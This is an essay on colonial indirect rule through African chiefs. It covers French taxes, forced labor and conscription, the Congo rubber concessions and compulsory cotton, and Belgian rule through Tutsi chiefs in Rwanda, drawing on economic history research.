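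Müller-Crepon's research for the African Economic History Network supports Crowder's view that British and French rule differed on average. Where the British found centralized states, they posted fewer administrators, and the native treasuries had larger budgets. In French colonies this pattern was absent or reversed. The evidence therefore supports Crowder's distinction better on what chiefs controlled than on how they gained their positions.

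### How a chief met his quotas

The commandant proposed a rate for the annual head tax, and the lieutenant governor approved it. The commandant then multiplied the rate by the estimated number of taxpayers in each village. *Enforcing Colonial Rule* (Cogneau and Mo, 2024) explains that most tax rolls, especially in the early years, gave only this number and the chief's name. The chief had to find the people and the money. Women paid as well as men, and at first so did children as young as eight. By the late 1930s the minimum age in most of the federation was about 14.

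Chiefs received a small wage and a rebate, which was a share of the tax they collected. On average, wages came to about 2 percent of the tax and rebates to slightly more than 4 percent. In the settled emirates of Northern Nigeria, half the tax went to the emir and his officials.

The second demand was for *prestations*, days of unpaid work on roads, telegraph lines and other public projects. A decree of November 1912 imposed them on healthy adult men in French West Africa, and Equatorial Africa followed in 1915. The commandant usually decided how many days each man owed. *Financing the African Colonial State* (Van Waijenburg, 2015) reports that men working more than five kilometers from home were supposed to receive rations, and that the work was not supposed to interfere with the main farming seasons. Europeans and a few French-educated Africans could pay instead of working. In the 1920s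 officials extended this option to more people, but few Africans used it.

Officials often ignored the limits on compulsory labor. In 1914 an administrator in Ivory Coast reported that some men had worked for several months in a row, leaving their crops untended, and that there was famine in the area. In the mid-1930s men in French West Africa were officially required to work about eight days a year, but one observer wrote that most worked thirty to forty. After touring the federation later in the decade, Governor-General Marcel de Coppet reported violations "constantly and everywhere," including women and children at work.

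Chiefs also helped supply soldiers. During the First World War, officials asked them directly for recruits, and more than 25,000 West Africans died on the French front. After 1920 the army used a lottery. Each winter, chiefs helped the commandant list the young men of the district, who had to report for a medical examination. In an average district the list had about 2,500 names. Nearly a fifth of the men stayed away, and the examiners accepted about 23 percent of those who came. The army took volunteers first and filled the rest of its quota, about 146 men, by lot. Conscripts served three years. Absentees whom the authorities caught went straight into the army unless they were clearly unfit.

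The lottery left chiefs less room to choose who served. They had more discretion when officials wanted workers for railways, plantations or mines, because officials specified only the number. A chief could spare the sons of influential families and send slaves or their descendants instead. Contracts usually lasted six months to a year, at wages the government set below the market rate. Officials were uneasy about recruiting for private companies, but thought the companies would behave worse if they recruited workers themselves.

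The most notorious project was the Congo-Océan railway, which ran from Brazzaville to the Atlantic coast. Recruiters favored the Sara people of southern Chad, whom they considered docile. Of about 127,000 men recruited between 1922 and 1934, more than 14,000 died.

Under a legal code called the *indigénat*, French officials could punish African subjects without trial for refusing to pay the tax or do required labor. A chief who missed his quota could face a fine or lose his post. The writer Geoffrey Gorer, who traveled in the region in the 1930s, reported that chiefs could also be imprisoned or exiled, and he called canton chiefs "scapegoats" for the collection of money and men. Villagers had no legal way to dismiss a chief the French had imposed on them. In Ivory Coast, they often elected a "real" chief in secret.

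### The tax in days of labor

Cogneau and Mo put the average head tax between 1919 and 1949 at 16 francs in 1937 prices, and the average adult's income at about 650 francs a year. The tax therefore took about nine days' income a year from the average adult.

A married couple with no children old enough to pay owed two taxes totaling 32 francs, or 18 days' income. The husband also owed *prestations*, which averaged 8.5 days per eligible man in 1925, bringing the couple's total to about 26 days. If he worked 30 days on the roads, as many men reportedly did, the total was 48. A family that sold little for cash may have found the tax harder to pay than these averages suggest.

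Suppose the couple's village had 100 people on its tax roll and therefore owed 1,600 francs. If ten of them left for the Gold Coast and the commandant did not correct the roll, the chief had to collect almost 18 francs from each of the other ninety. Mamdani writes that those who remained also had to work the days owed by absent or dead men. If the chief collected the full 1,600 francs and kept a rebate of 4 percent, he earned 64 francs, about five weeks' income for an average adult.

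### How much the French extracted

Colonial budgets recorded the head tax but not the value of unpaid labor. Van Waijenburg estimated this value by assuming that the men who owed *prestations* made up a fifth of the population. She multiplied their number by the official number of days each man owed and by an unskilled worker's daily wage, then compared the result with the colony's revenue.

| Colony | 1913–15 | 1920 | 1929 | 1934 |
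|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oubangui-Chari | 142% | 58% | 16% | 41% |
| Chad | 97% | 31% | 29% | 51% |
| Ivory Coast | 50% | 24% | 11% | 21% |
| French Sudan (now Mali) | 42% | 24% | 15% | 21% |
| Dahomey | 21% | 14% | 18% | 47% |
| Upper Volta | no data | 97% | 38% | 32% |

*Value of unpaid labor as a percentage of the colony's reported revenue*

Van Waijenburg's 2015 paper states that labor was at first worth far more than all reported revenue in most of the colonies, but its estimates show this for only one of the eleven colonies with figures for 1913–15. The journal version, *Financing the African Colonial State* (2018), makes the weaker claim that labor was the largest component of early budgets in most places. This is plausible, since a colony's cash revenue came from several taxes.

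Both versions treat the estimates as a minimum, because they count only the days officially required. If men worked thirty days when the rules required eight, the true value could have been almost four times as high. But the method also pushes the estimates up by assuming that forced workers did as much as hired ones and that nobody deserted. Perhaps 10 percent of workers deserted where conditions were worst.

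Forced labor also took up many more days than the military draft. In 1925, men in six West African colonies worked about 20 million days of *prestations*. Conscripts served about 7 million days, and reservists whom the army sent to public works added 1.5 million.

Cogneau and Mo found that districts met 99.4 percent of their military quotas on average. They also estimated how many people should have paid the head tax, and found that the average district raised about 85 percent of the expected total. Dahomey raised only 66 percent under their middle population estimate, while Ivory Coast, Guinea and Upper Volta raised more than 90 percent.

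These tax figures are less certain than the military ones because the researchers had to estimate the population with a demographic model. In a few years, collection rates in Guinea and Upper Volta seem to have exceeded 100 percent. Cogneau and Mo think officials probably overestimated the number of taxpayers and demanded too much from the chiefs. A high collection rate therefore shows that the money arrived, but some people may have paid more than the law required.

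### Flight, revolt and abolition

People from Ivory Coast and Upper Volta escaped the draft by moving to the British Gold Coast, often for a season at a time. Within French territory, absenteeism was higher in districts that were large or near a seaport. But the army needed so few of the fit men that it rarely missed a quota because of absentees.

Open revolt was more common during the First World War, when people rose against recruitment in part of French Sudan in 1915, after a severe drought, and in western Upper Volta and Dahomey. Between the wars, protests were more often about taxes. The head tax rose steeply from 1926 to 1933, and by 1933 officials reported tax protests in more than a fifth of districts. Cogneau and Mo estimate that a 10 percent increase in the tax raised the chance of a new protest by about one percentage point, from an average of 8 percent. The estimate is less reliable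 when they compare only districts of the same colony in the same year.

The protests had some effect. Governors kept the tax roughly stable from 1933 to 1936, then began raising it again. They responded less to hardship that did not lead to protest. When a severe drought struck thirteen poor districts in 1937–38, the government gave them no special tax relief.

International pressure was slow to change French practice. In 1930 the International Labour Organization adopted a convention that banned forced labor for private employers and restricted it on public works. France ratified it in 1937 but continued to evade its rules. In some places the government replaced labor days with an additional head tax in cash.

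France abolished the *indigénat* and forced labor in 1946. The military draft continued, and some West African soldiers later fought for France in Indochina and Algeria. Canton chiefs kept their posts but were widely resented for the work they had done. In 1957, shortly before Guinea's independence, its government leader, Sékou Touré, decided to abolish the posts. The government consulted 22 district commandants, most of them French, and only four thought the canton chiefs still had a useful role. Few Guineans protested the abolition.

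### The old border in Cameroon

Britain and France divided the German colony of Cameroon during the First World War. Britain ran its share as part of Nigeria and used native administration there. The southern part of the British share joined independent Cameroon in 1961, so the old colonial border now lies inside a single country. Researchers can therefore compare people who live under the same national government but whose ancestors had different colonial rulers.

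Gueyap Kounga used two rounds of Afrobarometer, a public opinion survey, to compare 454 people living within 100 kilometers of this line. Those on the formerly British side were 22 to 26 percentage points more likely to trust traditional leaders "somewhat" or "a lot." The gap remained after adjustments for distance to the border, education, religion and living conditions. The line cut through the Grassfields, where peoples had similar traditions of chieftaincy, so the difference is less likely to predate colonial rule.

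Strong chiefdoms also survived on the French side. Gueyap Kounga therefore suggests that French rule did more to damage the chiefs' reputation, by making them collect taxes and recruit forced labor, than to destroy chieftaincy.

The evidence for this explanation is still limited. The border also separates areas with different school languages, legal traditions and political histories since 1961, and people have moved across it for sixty years. The second survey took place in 2018, after an armed conflict had begun in the English-speaking regions, and Gueyap Kounga has not yet analyzed the earlier survey separately. The sample is also small, and the most heavily adjusted estimate, 26 points, has a margin of error from about 12 to 41, which a stricter method would probably widen.

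Other differences at the same border suggest that the chiefs' reputation is not the only factor. *Comparing British and French Colonial Legacies* found more household wealth and piped water in rural areas on the British side. Letsa and Wilfahrt tested three possible reasons for such an advantage: stronger local communities, more powerful chiefs and stronger ethnic identities. They found the most support for stronger local communities, as people on the British side were more likely to take action locally and to regard their local institutions as legitimate. The evidence that their chiefs were more powerful was mixed.

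The two studies are compatible, because people can trust a chief who has little power. But if people on the British side think better of local institutions in general, some of the gap in trust may have little to do with what chiefs did under colonial rule. More trust also doesn't necessarily mean better government, as shown in Sierra Leone, where people respected the least constrained chiefs.

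## The Congo: rubber, compulsory crops and village chiefs

South of French Equatorial Africa, chiefs had to satisfy private companies as well as officials. All the colonial powers granted concessions, which gave companies the right to exploit an area's natural resources (Lowes and Montero 2021, *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule*). The most notorious were in the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium ruled as his personal colony from 1885 until Belgium annexed it in 1908.

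### How the companies obtained rubber

The Free State had too few posts to govern most of its territory. *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo* (Roes 2010) describes how it delegated power to local rulers and to mercenaries, whom it renamed allied chiefs. The armed groups in *On the Origins of Direct Rule* later delegated power to local rulers too. In 1891 the Free State claimed all "vacant" land, including most of the rubber forests, and leased large parts of it to companies. It then treated rubber as a tax that Africans owed.

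In 1892 two companies, Abir and Anversoise, received the rights to the rubber in two northern river basins. Leopold was the majority shareholder in both. Each company post had one or two European agents, who counted the men in the surrounding villages and set quotas of about 4 kilograms of dried rubber per man every two weeks. Around Baringa, men spent about ten of every fourteen days in the forest collecting rubber, or some 260 days a year, far more than men in French West Africa worked unpaid.

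Two agents could not enforce such quotas alone, so each new post had 25 to 80 sentries with rifles, and another 65 to 100 with older guns lived in the villages. The companies recruited the sentries from other regions so that they would be willing to use violence. If a man missed his quota, the sentries could whip, jail or kill him, or hold his relatives hostage until he delivered.

The chief was responsible for the whole village, including the quotas of people who had moved away, which gave chiefs a reason to stop anyone from leaving. The companies jailed, replaced or killed chiefs who would not cooperate. Records from July 1902 show 44 imprisoned chiefs in the villages around a single post.

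In many villages, power passed to the head sentry, called the *kapita*. He recruited eight to ten bodyguards and humiliated respected villagers, for example by making lineage heads carry rubbish alongside slaves. Some sentries settled disputes in place of the headmen and married the headmen's wives and daughters. In Lingala, a language of the region, *kapita* now means "chief." By Müller-Crepon's measure, this was closer to direct rule, even though an African gave the orders in the village.

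By 1905 the companies had nearly exhausted the wild rubber, and they left the following year. Lowes and Montero cite an estimate, which historians still dispute, that about 10 million people, half the Congo's population, died between 1880 and 1920, many of them from famine and disease.

### Chiefdoms and sectors

The Congo's northern forests had no kingdom like the one in Rwanda, where Belgium later ruled through Tutsi chiefs. The Free State had begun dividing the country into chiefdoms in 1906, and a Belgian decree of May 2, 1910, gave their chiefs more duties. The chiefs helped collect taxes, kept order, supplied men for public works and reported anything unusual to the nearest post. Every African had to belong to a chiefdom and needed an official's permission to leave it.

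*After Red Rubber*, by Van Oost and Henriet, traces these changes in Aruwimi, a rubber district about twice the size of Belgium. The district had 55 chiefs in 1908 and 293 chiefs and subchiefs in 1912. The 1912 figure includes a lower rank, so it overstates the growth in chiefdoms, but it shows how many new posts officials were filling. Some subchiefs soon competed with their chiefs for power.

Officials later merged many small chiefdoms into larger units called sectors, under a 1933 decree. Chiefdoms and sectors both still exist. According to *Chiefdoms and sectors of the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, recognized traditional leaders head the chiefdoms, while the government appoints the sector chiefs. A sector chief could therefore govern villages that had never accepted his family's authority.

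### How much changed by 1914?

On paper, Belgium dismantled Leopold's system quickly. The colony's 1908 charter banned forced labor for private companies, and a decree of March 1910 phased out the rubber tax, one zone at a time, by July 1912. The government also stopped requiring Africans to supply food. An early budget paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives lists this change among the reasons the colony's costs were rising, so the reform did have practical effects.

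But the rubber was running out anyway. The yield of Aruwimi's rubber tax fell from about 184 tons in 1907 to less than 13 in 1911, partly because the vines had died and partly because the government had begun to abolish the tax. As the vines became scarcer, collectors had to go deeper into the forest. Van Oost and Henriet think conditions may have worsened in the first years of Belgian rule.

The district's main company, the Compagnie du Lomami, had 43 agents in 1908, more than the state had officials in all of Aruwimi. The company's agents still took armed men into villages to demand rubber. In July 1908 one village could not deliver its tax in cassava bread because, its guard said, the company had taken all the women away to work. Officials withdrew some agents' gun permits, and in 1912 the authorities arrested five agents after British consuls complained.

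In April 1910 District Commissioner Lund ordered an attack on five villages he considered rebellious, and soldiers killed 167 men, women and children. Another operation in the district that year killed 258 people. The colony's governor-general condemned Lund's conduct, but neither Lund nor his officers were prosecuted after they returned to Europe.

One case shows how little protection a chief could offer. An official named Joseph Dandoy abducted a girl of about twelve. When she fled to her parents, he threatened to arrest her father and told the local chief, Likoye, to bring her back. Likoye obeyed because he did not want trouble with Dandoy. A court acquitted Dandoy, but the government removed him in 1914, partly because he had damaged its relations with chiefs and villagers.

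After the Belgian takeover, senior officials investigated killings that their predecessors had often tolerated, and field officers had to justify violence in writing. The reformer E. D. Morel, who had led the campaign against Leopold's rule, went too far when he wrote that the takeover had brought "no change whatsoever." But in Aruwimi these changes did little to stop the violence. The district may not have been typical, since the Lomami company's territory still had no chiefdoms in 1911. The evidence therefore shows more about how late reform reached company land than about how people fared under the new chiefs.

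Forced labor for companies also continued elsewhere in the Congo. Few people wanted the hard, badly paid work at Lever Brothers' palm oil business there. Port Sunlight Village Trust's *Racism, the Belgian Congo and William Lever* (2022) cites evidence that company managers, officials and local chiefs together forced people to do it.

### Compulsory cotton

In 1917 the colonial government made two days of farm work a week compulsory. It used this labor mainly to grow cotton for Belgium's textile mills, according to *Rural Society and Cotton in Colonial Zaire* (Likaka, 1997). From 1921 it gave companies zones in which they alone could buy cotton. Farmers in these zones could not refuse to sell or switch to another cash crop.

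Officials assigned each household a plot, which grew from only 0.03 hectares in 1919 to half a hectare by 1931 and more than a hectare in some areas during the Second World War. The Department of Agriculture's figures imply that a hectare took 184 to 237 days of work, at about five hours a day. Half a hectare therefore took 92 to 119 days, close to the two days a week in the decree, but a full hectare took about twice that. The rules referred only to the "healthy adult male," which hid the large share of the work that women and children did.

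The penalties became harsher over time:

| Year | Penalty for failing to grow the required crops |
|---|---|
| 1917 | None specified |
| 1918 | 7 days of hard labor and a fine of 200 francs |
| 1933 | 7 days in prison and a fine of 100 francs |
| 1942 | Prison term raised to one month |

In practice, the usual sentence was fifteen days in prison and a fine of 100 francs, which was more than some households earned from cotton in a year. Police also whipped people in the fields without a trial.

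Chiefs' courts imposed many of the sentences, so a farmer who fell behind could face a judge whose own income depended on the harvest. The government had created these courts in 1926 to settle disputes between Africans, but agricultural officers, missionaries and company agents put pressure on them. In 1955 the council of Orientale Province admitted that the courts' role was already "predominantly repressive."

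Chiefs received a bonus for each kilogram of cotton their people sold, and the companies funded these bonuses by paying farmers less. In one northern district in the 1930–31 season, some households had only 66.50 francs left after tax, while Chief Gilima received 21,000 francs in bonuses. Chiefs were also exempt from tax and forced labor, and they could get rid of opponents by sending them to labor recruiters.

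The head tax put further pressure on farmers to grow cotton. In the cotton areas it rose from a minimum of 2.30 francs in 1922 to 17.50 francs in 1930, although inflation accounts for some of the increase. Where people resisted cotton but could earn money in other ways, officials demanded the tax in cotton.

The government relied on cotton monitors as well as chiefs. The monitors, many of them former soldiers, worked for the government or the companies, measuring plots and reporting farmers who fell behind. This probably made it harder for a chief to protect anyone, but villagers often blamed the chief, whom they knew. In the 1940s people in the Lomami district sang that "the worst person is the chief."

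Farmers rarely rebelled openly, but some roasted or boiled the seeds before planting them, made their plots smaller or fled into the forest. From 1936 the government relied more on incentives. It raised the price of cotton from 1 franc a kilogram in 1937 to 2.77 francs in 1941 and gave out tools and salt, though it kept the penalties. Output grew from 30,600 tons in 1930 to 127,000 in 1939.

### Comparing villages on either side of the rubber border

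Lowes and Montero tested whether the rubber concessions still affected people a century later. Comparing the concessions with the rest of the country could mislead, because companies may have chosen areas that were already different. But Europeans had mapped little of the interior by 1892, so the contracts for Abir and Anversoise defined the concessions by river basin. Two neighboring villages could fall on different sides of a border only because their streams flowed into different rivers. The borders did not follow those of ethnic groups or present-day provinces, and villagers had no say in them.

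The land on both sides was similar in elevation, rainfall, disease risk and distance from the capital. Evidence about the people who lived there before 1892 is more limited. For example, information on whether they had centralized governments covers only 11 ethnic groups.

The researchers used data from household surveys in 2007 and 2014 on people who lived within 100 kilometers of the border. They used a method called regression discontinuity, which allowed for gradual changes in outcomes with distance from the border and measured any sudden jump at it.

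| Outcome | Average in the sample | Difference just inside the concessions |
|---|---|---|
| Schooling | 5.1 years | 1.4 years less |
| Able to read at least a little | 47 percent | 15 percentage points lower |
| Household wealth score | not comparable | about a quarter lower |
| Women's height for their age | 26th percentile | 9 percentile points lower |
| Children's height for their age | 25th percentile | 9 percentile points lower |

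The wealth score is based on household possessions, so a score that is a quarter lower does not mean income is a quarter lower. The sample includes more than 4,000 people but only 85 survey locations, which makes the estimates imprecise. The true gap in schooling could plausibly be between 0.2 and 2.6 years.

River basins might differ from their surroundings even without rubber companies, so the researchers made the same comparison at the borders of the country's other major basins. Most of the gaps there were smaller. Places with earlier rubber posts and larger harvests also had worse outcomes. They found no sign that missionaries or later colonial investment had favored one side.

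Migration is harder to rule out because nobody recorded who fled during the rubber years. The researchers calculate that it could explain the whole gap only if a great many of the most able people had left. Villages outside the concessions also suffered colonial violence, so the comparison measures the effect of heavier exploitation and probably understates the total harm. It also cannot separate the effects of violence from those of ruling through chiefs, since the companies used both.

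### Chiefs and trust in the former concessions

To study the chiefs, the researchers interviewed 520 people in 2015 in Gemena, a town near the Anversoise border. Colonial officials founded Gemena in the 1920s, so nearly every family came from somewhere else, about half of them from inside a former concession. The interviewees described the villages their families came from.

About half of those who knew how their village chose its chief said it held elections. Villages inside the concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to hold elections and more often took their chief from a single ruling lineage. Their chiefs were also less likely to maintain roads and schools or settle disputes. People from inside and outside the concessions showed no clear difference in respect for chiefs, whereas in Sierra Leone the least constrained chiefs received more respect.

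Lowes and Montero suggest that the companies installed obedient chiefs and that colonial officials later recognized the chiefs' families as ruling lineages, sometimes by giving them medals. But in the few ethnic groups for which the study has historical data, village headmen had nearly always been hereditary on both sides of the border. The concessions may have changed which families ruled or slowed the spread of elections, but they probably did not introduce hereditary rule.

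People from the former concessions trusted others more, felt closer to them and were more likely to say that income should be shared. The researchers had expected the violence to leave people less trusting. The results of two games were less clear. When participants could give some of their own money to a stranger, the groups were equally generous. In the other game, a stranger had earned money by tapping dots on a screen, and participants chose how much of it to take. People from the concessions took about 5 percentage points more, compared with an average of 41 percent. Lowes and Montero interpret this as support for redistribution, but participants kept the money they took.

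They attribute the trust to people having to help each other when chiefs could not protect them. They also suggest that this mutual help let bad chiefs stay in power, because villagers depended less on their chiefs. The only evidence for this second claim is a correlation between stronger sharing norms and chiefs who provided less.

Among people who had moved to the town of Gemena, those from the concessions had less education and income than other migrants. Among the migrants' descendants, these gaps had largely disappeared, although those with roots in the concessions were still more in favor of sharing. This suggests that conditions in the villages, rather than the habit of sharing, kept people poor, though people who move to a town may differ from those who stay.

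## Rwanda: Belgian rule through Tutsi chiefs

Belgian forces took Rwanda from Germany in 1916, and Belgium governed it until 1962, first under a League of Nations mandate and later as a United Nations trust territory. Unlike the rubber districts of the Congo, Rwanda already had a king, a court and chiefs. The Belgians kept them and sent very few administrators of their own, but they changed who could be a chief and how much power he had. By the end of Belgian rule, nearly all the chiefs were Tutsi, a group that made up about a sixth of the population. Most of the people the chiefs governed were Hutu, and fewer than one in a hundred were Twa.

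### Hutu, Tutsi and Twa before colonial rule

Tutsi, Hutu and Twa all spoke Kinyarwanda and lived on the same hills, and many clans included members of all three groups. Tutsi were mainly herders, Hutu mainly farmers, and Twa hunters or potters. The labels also carried status. People inherited their label from their fathers, but it could change. A Hutu family that acquired cattle and powerful friends might count as Tutsi after a few generations, and a Tutsi family that lost its herd might become Hutu.

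The labels Hutu and Tutsi only partly matched class, as Petra Vervust shows from colonial and missionary archives in *The Relative Importance of Ethnicity, Class and Race in Colonial Rwanda* (2012). Some rich Hutu had clients of their own, and many ordinary Tutsi worked for patrons. Data from the mid-1950s suggest that rural Hutu and Tutsi had similar incomes. At the top, however, Codere's *Power in Ruanda* describes an aristocratic Tutsi minority with a monopoly of power, to whom the Hutu submitted because they had no choice.

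The kingdom had grown from a small area in central Rwanda, mostly after 1700. It had no writing or money. According to *The Origins of Violence in Rwanda* (Heldring 2019), the kings collected tribute by making the heads of kinship groups their clients and backing them with the army.

King Rwabugiri, who ruled from about 1860 to 1895, tightened this system. His chiefs took control of land that had belonged to lineages and made people work in return for the right to farm it. This labor service, called *uburetwa*, included digging the chief's fields and commonly took two days out of five. Only Hutu owed it, and even poor Tutsi who owned no more than their Hutu neighbors were exempt.

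The historian Jan Vansina concluded in *Antecedents to Modern Rwanda* (2004) that the court had split society into Tutsi and Hutu before Europeans took over. Earlier, people had ranked families on a much finer scale, by occupation and wealth. If he is right, the Belgians did not invent the division.

But the court had not imposed it everywhere. Kinyaga, in the southwest, came under direct royal administration only near the end of the nineteenth century. Newbury (1974), in *Deux lignages au Kinyaga*, traced one Tutsi and one Hutu lineage there and found that the change weakened kinship ties. In the north, people refused to pay the king's Tutsi tax collectors. Some people in outlying regions had never thought of themselves as Hutu, Tutsi or Twa. German and then Belgian troops helped the court subdue these areas, but it did not have secure authority over the whole country until about 1931.

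### From three chiefs to one

In much of the kingdom, each hill had three chiefs. One was in charge of farmland and its dues, another was in charge of pasture, and a third was in charge of the men and called them up for the army. The land chief was sometimes Hutu. A farmer who had trouble with one chief could seek protection from another, and the chiefs had reason to report each other's abuses to the king. This gave people some room to bargain, though it did not guarantee fair treatment.

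Belgian officials found the overlap confusing and inefficient. From 1926 they merged the three posts into one and put subchiefs under the new chief. He was responsible for taxes, labor and order on every hill in his chiefdom, and he usually controlled the local court. The merger removed a check on chiefs' power, much as colonial law had done in Sierra Leone by making it harder for people to appeal to a neighboring ruler.

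The Belgians gave nearly all the merged posts to Tutsi and dismissed Hutu chiefs and subchiefs. Some officials had considered removing the Tutsi instead, but Léon Classe, the head of the Catholic mission, warned them that this would lead to anarchy and anti-European communism. By 1959, according to the historian Gérard Prunier, Tutsi held 43 of the 45 chiefs' posts and 549 of the 559 subchiefs' posts. In proportion to their share of the population, they would have held about 7 chiefs' posts and 93 subchiefs' posts.

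King Musinga had distrusted the Belgians from the start because he believed they wanted to get rid of the nobility. He also refused to become a Christian. In November 1931 the Belgians deposed him and installed his son Rudahigwa, who had attended a government school for the sons of chiefs. The new king still had a formal part in appointing chiefs, but his father's removal had shown that the Belgians had final authority. A chief who displeased them could lose his post, but the people on his hills could not dismiss him.

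### The racial theory and the schools

Europeans justified the choice of Tutsi with the "Hamitic hypothesis," the theory that a superior people from Ethiopia or Egypt had brought civilization to the rest of Africa. They believed the tall aristocrats at court were descended from these invaders. The theory made Tutsi rule seem natural and turned a distinction of status into one of race.

The court helped spread this view of the past. At the beginning of colonial rule, Musinga described the Tutsi as rulers and the Hutu as subjects. Linden's *The White Fathers Mission in Rwanda 1900-1932* describes how Catholic clergy promoted an account of history shaped at the Tutsi court, and how this account influenced the political thinking of both Rwandans and Europeans. The missionary Peter Schumacher, for example, relied on four main informants, all trained at Rwabugiri's court. When he asked them how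 many Tutsi there were, they guessed that Tutsi and Twa together made up just under a third of the population. They apparently knew little about people outside their own circle.

Classe had known in 1916 that the word "Tutsi" meant different things in different regions, but he became the best-known defender of rule by Tutsi. His missions gave most of their advanced places to Tutsi, and the government did the same at its secondary school in Astrida (now Huye), which trained clerks and future chiefs. The school had 45 Tutsi and 9 Hutu students in 1932, 46 Tutsi and 3 Hutu in 1945, and 279 Tutsi and 143 Hutu in 1959, according to figures published by the political scientist René Lemarchand. Until the last years of Belgian rule, a Hutu who wanted more than primary schooling generally had to train for the priesthood.

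### Taxes, roads and compulsory crops

The Germans had introduced a head tax of one rupee on every man able to work. Chiefs listed the taxpayers, collected the money and sent anyone who could not pay to do twenty days of public works. Wintgens, the official in charge, reported that people paid willingly because they hoped for protection from the Tutsi chiefs. The missionaries at Nyundo had correctly predicted in 1905 that colonial taxes would increase the chiefs' power.

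The Belgians introduced their own head tax in 1917. In the southeast in 1918, one official planned to collect two and a half rupees from each Tutsi and one and a half from each Hutu. The chief would keep half a rupee of each payment, which was a third of what a Hutu paid. Rates varied from place to place. At the Mibirizi mission in 1920, Hutu paid two francs and Tutsi five. The missionary who kept the station's diary saw no reason for the difference, since the Tutsi there had no more money than their neighbors.

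The same diary records how the official, Hanard, treated Alfredi, a minor chief who failed to bring in taxes. Too few taxpayers had come forward, so Hanard threatened to seize cattle and cut down banana trees. The next morning Alfredi said he did not have a franc. Hanard had him beaten with about twenty strokes and kicked him in the chest. Alfredi then found thirteen taxpayers. Another 180 men followed, most of whom lied about which hill they lived on. Hanard got his money, but he could not have known which villages had paid. Beatings became so common that Rwandans remembered Belgian rule as the "time of the whip."

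Forced labor became heavier partly because of Belgian reforms. The Belgians reduced *uburetwa* in stages, to one day in seven by the late 1920s, but they required it from each adult man, whereas chiefs had required it from a lineage. For example, a lineage with five adult men that had sent one of them to work two days in five would have owed about 146 days a year before the change, and 260 at one day a week for each man. Men also owed labor on public works. In the northern district of Mulera in 1928, this was fifteen days a year for every able-bodied man, recorded on a personal work card. A Hutu man there who did both kinds of work gave up 67 days a year.

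Chiefs also had to make people plant reserve food crops against famine and, from the 1930s, coffee for export, much as chiefs in the Congo enforced cotton growing. Each new duty gave a chief another reason to punish people and another chance to use their labor for his own benefit.

Officially, Tutsi had to do public works too. Chiefs in the district of Gabiro kept asking the Belgian administrator whether Tutsi, or cattle owners, really had to do this work. In 1931 he answered that anyone rich enough could pay for a substitute, as rich Belgians had once done to avoid military service. The aristocracy considered manual labor a disgrace. The court had punished nobles by giving them a hoe, and Schumacher reported that three Tutsi killed themselves when officials ordered them to build roads. But Tutsi without money could not hire a substitute, and Vervust concludes that in practice wealth often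 mattered more than ethnicity.

Catharine Newbury argued in *The Cohesion of Oppression* (1988) that these demands gave Hutu a common political identity. Farmers in Kinyaga and in the north had previously had little in common, but now they all had to work for chiefs who were almost always Tutsi. Vervust's evidence on poor Tutsi does not contradict this, since farmers could see that nearly all powerful people were Tutsi even if they knew that not all Tutsi were powerful.

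### Identity booklets and the "ten cows"

In the second half of 1930, during the first general census of able-bodied men, the Belgians began issuing identity booklets on a large scale. Léon Saur's *Rwanda: Identity Papers under Belgian Colonial Occupation* describes them as portable personal files of 16 to 24 pages. They seem to have served mainly to identify the holder and to check that he had paid his tax. The fourth page gave his "race." A model published in 1944 had the three options for race already printed, a separate line for the clan, and spaces for a fingerprint and the holder's height. Women had no booklets and appeared in those of their husbands or guardians.

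Vervust found no archival evidence for the popular story that the Belgians registered every man with ten or more cows as Tutsi and everyone else as Hutu. The number ten does appear in the archives in other contexts. In 1921 the owner of ten cattle paid a higher tax, and in 1927 one court could hear cases worth up to ten cattle. From 1938 "rich Tutsi" with at least ten cattle could buy their way out of *uburetwa*, which implies that some Tutsi now owed it, at least in law. Officials used cattle to identify the rich because they could not infer wealth from the word "Tutsi". Studies of individual hills in the late 1920s list Tutsi with three or five cattle and Hutu with ten, eighteen and forty.

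These hill studies are strong evidence against a general rule, but they predate the booklets. The political scientist Filip Reyntjens wrote in 1985 that the 1956 census had counted everyone with at least fifteen cows as Tutsi. Mahmood Mamdani, in *When Victims Become Killers* (2001), accepts that cattle were one criterion among several. Some local officials may well have used a man's herd to settle a doubtful case. The archives do not support the larger claim that Belgians created the two groups by counting cows.

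Rwandans did much of the classifying themselves. Subchiefs carried out the census and asked people which group they belonged to. Around Astrida, many Hutu who had grown rich declared themselves Tutsi. In Nyanza, the royal capital, the nobles removed several families "of dubious origins" from the Tutsi category. The administrator said this was why the Tutsi share had fallen by nearly two percentage points in a year, to 10.5 percent in 1936. Other people bought Tutsi papers. But once the booklets were issued, people could no longer be Tutsi in one setting and Hutu in another.

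The 1956 census recorded the population as 82.7 percent Hutu, 16.6 percent Tutsi and 0.7 percent Twa. Earlier estimates of the Tutsi share had been as low as 1 percent because Europeans had counted only the elite, whereas officials now classed Tutsi farmers with no cattle as the same race as the king.

### The revolution of 1959–61

By the mid-1950s the Tutsi elite had stopped defending the racial theory. King Rudahigwa said that nothing distinguished a Tutsi from a Hutu and wanted to remove the labels from official papers. In March 1957 nine educated Hutu, including the journalist and future president Grégoire Kayibanda, published what became known as the Bahutu Manifesto. According to Infoplease's *Rwanda*, it demanded a share of power proportional to the Hutu population. The manifesto also opposed removing the labels, because without them nobody could prove that Tutsi held almost every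 post.

Several scholars cited in *Race, Violence and Independence* argue that a compromise was still possible at this point. A United Nations mission visited in 1957, but the only remedy it recommended was more education. The next year, members of the king's council declared that Hutu had always been the servants of the Tutsi and that the two groups therefore had no common heritage. According to *From colonisation to independence*, a council debate on the question then ended in deadlock, after which the Belgian administration openly took the Hutu side.

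Belgium had practical reasons to shift its support from the Tutsi to the Hutu. Tutsi leaders were now demanding early independence, and the United Nations wanted progress toward democracy. A younger generation of priests also sympathized with the Hutu. The administration allowed political parties in 1959.

Rudahigwa died suddenly that July, and many Tutsi suspected the Belgians of killing him. The court quickly installed his half-brother as Kigeli V. On November 1, young supporters of the monarchy attacked Dominique Mbonyumutwa, one of the few Hutu subchiefs. A false rumor spread that he was dead. Hutu bands burned thousands of Tutsi homes, and the king's supporters hunted down and killed Hutu leaders. Several hundred people died.

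During the violence, armed men also began using the booklets to identify Tutsi. Near the mission at Runaba, two of them demanded a homeowner's papers to find out whether he was Tutsi. His booklet listed him as Tutsi, but somebody had crossed out both words several times. The neighbors insisted it was unclear, and the men left the house standing.

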